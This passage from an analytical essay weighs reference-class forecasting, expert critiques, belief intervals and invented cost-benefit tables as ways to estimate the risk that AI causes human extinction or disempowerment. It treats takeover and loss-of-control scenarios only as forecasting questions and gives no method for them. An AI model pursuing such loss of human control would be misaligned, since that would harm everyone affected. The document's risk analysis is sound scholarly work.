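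Yudkowsky's own candidate reference classes were the origin of life and the point at which human designers began to do what only evolution had done before. From these he would conclude that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look far too cautious. He pointed out that whichever forecast came true, people could say afterwards that AI had always resembled the reference class behind it.

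His argument starts from the planning experiments that made the outside view popular. He compares predicting when someone will finish this year's Christmas shopping to drawing another ball from a barrel. The earlier cases are a good guide because the new one is as similar to them as they are to one another, and the causes are much the same each time.

He then argues that self-improving AI does not belong to any such reference class, because it differs too much from farming, the origin of life and the other proposed comparisons. With many loose classes available, choosing one amounts to choosing a forecast. He prefers to reason about causes, and accepts that this yields only weak, vague predictions.

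The experiments support the outside view best where cases are very similar, but forecasters have also used it with some success on looser comparisons. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) quotes Tetlock's example of a possible Greek exit from the euro. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could treat an exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Those classes still resemble a Greek exit much more closely than mammoths resemble people facing AI.

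Most of the classes in the earlier sections fail Yudkowsky's test. Mammoths and ground sloths have far more in common with each other than with a society that builds its own successor. The 111 colonised and uncolonised countries are also more like one another than like humanity as a whole. Inventions come closer to passing, but only because they vary so much that AI is hardly an outlier among them. They fail his other condition, that similar causes operate in every case.

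Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion with one extrapolation. He sees the inside and outside views as ends of a continuum, and thinks what matters is how well grounded a forecaster's concepts are. He asked Yudkowsky to look at the track record of people who had used concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". This is a fair challenge to Yudkowsky's alternative, because a causal argument that self-improving AI would advance very quickly also relies on general concepts, which people have tested even less than growth rates.

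Anyone who uses reference classes faces the reverse problem. A commenter on *Outside view as the main debiasing technique* observes that a forecaster needs an inside-view model to put a case into a class. To classify AI with new species, for example, a forecaster must already think that AI's abilities matter more than the fact that companies build and sell it.

Freitas-Groff finds the tennis objection informative but not very damaging. He argues that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the collection at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low probability. The first point assumes people can agree about plausibility, which they often can't, but the second holds even if they disagree. If someone puts extinction at 60%, a critic can see that most of the listed classes don't support it and ask why the megafauna should count for so much.

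### Whether to keep the term "outside view"

Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote about the conquistadors, thinks the term "outside view" has made these arguments worse. He has proposed that people instead name the method they are using. Besides forecasting from similar cases, people now use the term for extending a trend, averaging several models, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, or feeling that an idea is too strange to be true. He found that people had applied both "outside view" and "inside view" to the same model of AI progress, and guessed that only about a fifth of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class.

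His main worry is that people trust all these methods because of experiments that tested only one of them. He would call the looser comparisons analogies, a more modest term. Under his proposal, the 0.61% figure for inventions would be a reference class estimate that depends on a prior. The conquest of Mexico would be an analogy, and a sceptic's sense that extinction sounds like science fiction would be an intuition.

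Yudkowsky agreed about the misuse but predicted that people would start calling everything "reference class forecasting" instead. Another critic preferred to argue directly that people give some of these methods too much weight. Renaming the methods won't show which comparison is right, but it makes one common mistake harder, that of treating an analogy with the mammoths as if it were as accurate as a forecast of next year's Christmas shopping.

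### If no class fits

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparisons more firmly. They argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic of a probability only by counting similar events, deducing it from a reliable theory, or pointing to a good record of personal judgement. They think all three methods fail for extinction from AI, and conclude that governments should not base policy on such estimates. They don't object to the estimates as research or as a guide for private decisions.

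Narayanan and Kapoor accept that choosing any reference class involves some judgement, and that the problem is one of degree. A car insurer's estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts, which is accurate enough to sell insurance. Extinction from AI is much less like anything on record. They consider comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, and argue that none shows whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

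They are right about development, but Freitas-Groff is estimating what happens once superhuman AI exists, and the animal cases bear on that more directly. The objection is stronger for loss of control. Mammoths never controlled humans, so their extinction can't show how often a species loses control of something it built.

In a 2005 mailing-list exchange, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, one participant suggested finding a reference class for unique events by collecting predictions of events that the forecaster had called unlike anything before, and counting how many came true. Another replied that if the class isn't immediately obvious, you can't make one up and call it an outside view. In any case, the count would estimate how often such predictions come true, not how many people a predicted technology kills once it exists.

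Theory constrains estimates of the risk from asteroids better than estimates of the risk from AI. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can extrapolate to large ones, and physicists can estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky enough to ruin agriculture. No comparable theory connects the abilities of an AI system to the number of people it would kill.

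That leaves the forecaster's own record, which Narayanan and Kapoor examine by imagining two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same but never reports less than 1%, and so greatly exaggerates very small risks. They calculate how many forecasts it would take to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better score.

Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The two forecasters then differ on only 1% of events, and usually by very little. Under logarithmic scoring, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, their average scores differ by roughly ε², or 0.0001, where ε is the 1% floor. Random variation in the average of *N* scores is about √(0.1 / *N*), so detecting the difference takes around 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million, forecasts. Under the Brier score, which squares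 the errors, the difference shrinks to about ε³ and the number of forecasts needed rises to around 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

These totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would be identical on 99% of them and most of the noise would cancel. Under logarithmic scoring, about 100,000 questions would then be enough, or about 1,100 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. Only five or six of those 1,100 events would happen. A determined organiser could run such a test, but because it would measure skill at judging rare, ordinary events, the winner might still be wrong about AI.

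Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that scoring also encourages high estimates, since a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens receives an infinite penalty under the logarithmic rule. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that the risk is 0.01% and thinks that otherwise it is 10%. The best report is the average, about 1%, although the forecaster thinks the risk is probably much lower. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median, here 0.01%, may better match what people mean by a true belief. But a decision maker needs the average, because the forecaster's belief includes a one-in-ten chance that the risk is 10%.

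Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities can be useful for policy even when events are rare or unique. Hickman points out that they let others track who predicts AI progress accurately and that they complement tools such as scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasting AI's progress and economic effects, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about extinction, where a record of accurate predictions is hardest to obtain.

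If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no reference class fits, low estimates lose their support along with high ones. Yet they sometimes seem to rely on a low estimate. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her 15% estimate optimistic, they remarked that it was about a thousand times higher than what they would call techno-optimist. That implies a figure near 0.015%, which also needs justification.

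### What the collection excludes

Freitas-Groff thinks his reference classes are evidence against both very low and very high estimates. He thinks they show a risk large enough to take seriously, but most do not support a chance of extinction above one half. He writes that only the megafauna yield an extinction probability in the middle or upper double digits. His class of defective products also has a figure above one half, 58.5%, but that includes car recalls of every kind. Recalls over a risk of death affect 8.2% of models, and even those defects are far less severe than extinction.

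The number of classes below one half is weak evidence, because he chose the classes. A collection with five kinds of animal invasion and one kind of invention would have a different majority.

The clean record of inventions limits the average risk in the class more than the risk from any one member. It would be very surprising if each of the nine threatening categories had carried a risk of 40% or more. But if one category in ten carried a 90% risk and the rest carried none, the chance of getting through nine randomly chosen categories would be 0.91⁹, or 43%, so our clean record would be unsurprising. The record is therefore compatible with the view that AI is the dangerous exception.

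A better test is how much confidence in the species comparison each extreme estimate requires. If that comparison implies a 67% chance of extinction, someone who puts the overall risk below 1 in 10,000 can give the comparison at most about a 1 in 6,700 chance of being right. Someone who puts the risk above 50% must give it at least a 66% chance, even if every alternative implies 16.7%, the highest extinction figure from any other class in the earlier comparison. If the alternatives imply only 1%, the required confidence rises to 74%.

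Being two-thirds sure of a debatable comparison is a strong claim, but a much weaker one than being 99.985% sure it is wrong. On these figures, the collection of reference classes is stronger evidence against negligible risk than against even odds.

Both results depend on accepting 67% as a fifty-year risk. Someone who uses the 0.14% from ordinary years instead can give the species comparison a 7% chance of being right and still stay below 1 in 10,000. No weight on that comparison would then bring the total near 50%. The exclusions also apply only to extinction. Some of the disempowerment figures are close to 100%, so the collection doesn't set a similar upper limit on the risk of disempowerment.

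### Separating ignorance from chance

Someone who finds all these numbers too precise could report an interval instead, the simplest being Freitas-Groff's summary range of 0.01% to 16.7%. But the ends of that range depend on the same choices as any single number, and a forecaster with strong evidence on both sides could report the same range as one with hardly any evidence.

Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes a more structured method in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. He asks the reader to imagine rolling a six-sided die after seeing only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

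Only one of the six sides definitely has a star, so Belief, Lohn's term for how far the evidence supports a star, is 1/6. Two sides definitely don't have one, which leaves four that could, so what he calls Plausibility is 4/6. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. The gap between Belief and Plausibility, 3/6, represents ignorance about the three hidden sides. Once someone has seen all six, all three measures are equal.

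For AI, Lohn would replace a single probability with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, Plausibility is *C* + *I*, and probability is *C* / (*C* + *N*). For the die, *C*, *N* and *I* are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

The method shows how people with very different probabilities could agree about the evidence for catastrophe. Lohn starts from the two groups' initial medians in the 2023 project, about 0.1% and 25%, and constructs these possible views.

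| | Certain of catastrophe | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

In this example, the two groups' probabilities differ by a factor of 250, although their Belief is the same. They disagree about the case against catastrophe and about how much they don't know. Lohn doesn't claim that the real groups held these views. Given the reasons they offered, he expects that the concerned group was more certain of catastrophe, and the sceptics more certain of safety, than the example assumes.

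The same method can represent doubts about reference classes. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% of the weight to the species comparison, with its 67% rate, and 25% to inventions, at 0.6%, and assigns the remaining 70% to ignorance because AI may resemble neither. *C* is then 0.05 × 0.67 + 0.25 × 0.006, or 3.5%, and *N* is 26.5%. The Belief is 3.5%, the Plausibility is 73.5%, and the probability is 3.5 / 30, or about 12%. A forecaster who weighted the two classes in the same ratio but assigned nothing to ignorance would also get 12%, so the probability alone does not show how much weight went to ignorance.

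Converting these numbers to a probability still requires an assumption. Lohn's formula treats the unknown part as if it resembled the known part. If the forecaster instead splits the unknown 70% evenly between catastrophe and safety, the probability becomes 38.5%. With so much unknown, the answer depends mostly on how the forecaster treats the unknown part, much as an estimate from a short record depends on the prior.

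Combining several people's answers is no easier. Lohn considers two independent experts who assign 15% and 20% to catastrophe. If they treat the rest as ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%, and the Plausibility is 100%. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to safety, the weight is 3% on agreement about catastrophe, 68% on agreement about safety, and 29% on contradiction. One standard rule spreads the contradiction over the other two outcomes, which gives a Belief and Plausibility of 4.2%. Another counts it as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

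Lohn admits that having several rules that give different and sometimes paradoxical results is a serious shortcoming. He concedes that people may be worse at estimating Belief than probability, since they have practised it less. His main aim is better communication. He suggests that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

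### Deciding without a settled probability

A government doesn't always need to know where in the range the risk lies. Suppose, with invented costs and effects, that a programme of testing and safety research costs $10 billion and reduces the risk of extinction by a tenth. At the low end of the summary range, 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is 8 billion lives × 0.0001, or 800,000 lives, so the programme would prevent an expected 80,000 deaths. If the government values each life at $1 million, the programme is worth $80 billion, eight times its cost. This counts only people alive today.

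The programme breaks even at a risk of about 1 in 80,000. Two people who put the risk at 0.01% and 16.7% can therefore both support it without settling their disagreement. At the species class's lowest figure, 0.001%, the programme would be worth $8 billion, slightly less than it costs.

| Invented policy | Cost | Reduction in risk | Risk at which it breaks even | Worth its cost between 0.01% and 16.7%? |
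|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and research | $10 billion | One tenth | 0.00125% | Throughout |
| The same, but much less effective | $10 billion | One ten-thousandth | 1.25% | Only in the upper part |
| A long halt to AI development | $20 trillion | All of it | 0.25% | Only in the upper part |

The range is too wide to settle whether the halt is worth its $20 trillion cost. The halt would save lives worth an expected $800 billion if the probability of catastrophe is 0.01%, and more than $1,300 trillion if it is 16.7%. A government considering the halt would have to decide whether the risk is above the break-even point of 0.25%, and the reference classes fall on both sides of it.

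*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also argues for acting before the probability is settled. It claims that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive justifies further research and investment in precautions. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that complete uncertainty about how AI will turn out is no reason to expect safety, although some people treat it as one.

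The wide range is no reason to expect a policy to work either. A commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety* argues that nobody can usefully study a technology that doesn't exist yet, and that most safety research has no measurable effect on the risk. The second row of the table shows what happens if this is nearly true. Base rates don't help here because they describe how often something went wrong, not how much a precaution would have changed that frequency.

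Another reader, commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, adds that AI has no clear baseline for measuring a policy's effect. For an asteroid, one can estimate the risk if nobody acts, then estimate how much deflecting it would reduce that risk. But AI companies already try to make their systems controllable, because customers want products that follow instructions, so it's unclear how much safety work a forecast of catastrophe assumes.

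Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A third reader objected that if the estimates are too unreliable to justify restrictions, it's also hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. The reader added that policies should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom. This principle concerns government power and would still apply if the probability were well known.

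Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper objection is to the cost-benefit method itself. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. If extinction counts as almost infinitely bad because it would prevent countless future lives, any chance of it outweighs every other concern. The worked example avoids this by counting only people now alive. But Narayanan and Kapoor warn that multiplying billions of lives by a 1% risk would still justify drastic measures, even though no sound method produced the 1% figure.

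Freitas-Groff denies that the risk from AI is this kind of threat, because his reference classes give a non-speculative reason for concern. A probability of 1 in 10,000 is also not too small for governments to care about. His collection includes a US benchmark for acceptable cancer risk of one in a million, which is a hundred times lower. But cancer regulators can study doses and tumours, while the low-end figure for AI depends on which classes someone included and how they averaged them. If the true risk were one in a million, the $10 billion programme would be worth only $800 million.

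A government could not afford to act on every unsupported 1 in 10,000 estimate of catastrophe, because people can imagine a thousand ways for the world to end, including the alien landing that Narayanan and Kapoor use as an example, and a $10 billion programme for each would cost $10 trillion. The government could require some record of similar harm before spending. That rule would include AI, since more capable newcomers have wiped out other species, and would exclude aliens. But it would also have excluded nuclear weapons in 1944, when the reasons for taking them seriously came from physics rather than past cases.
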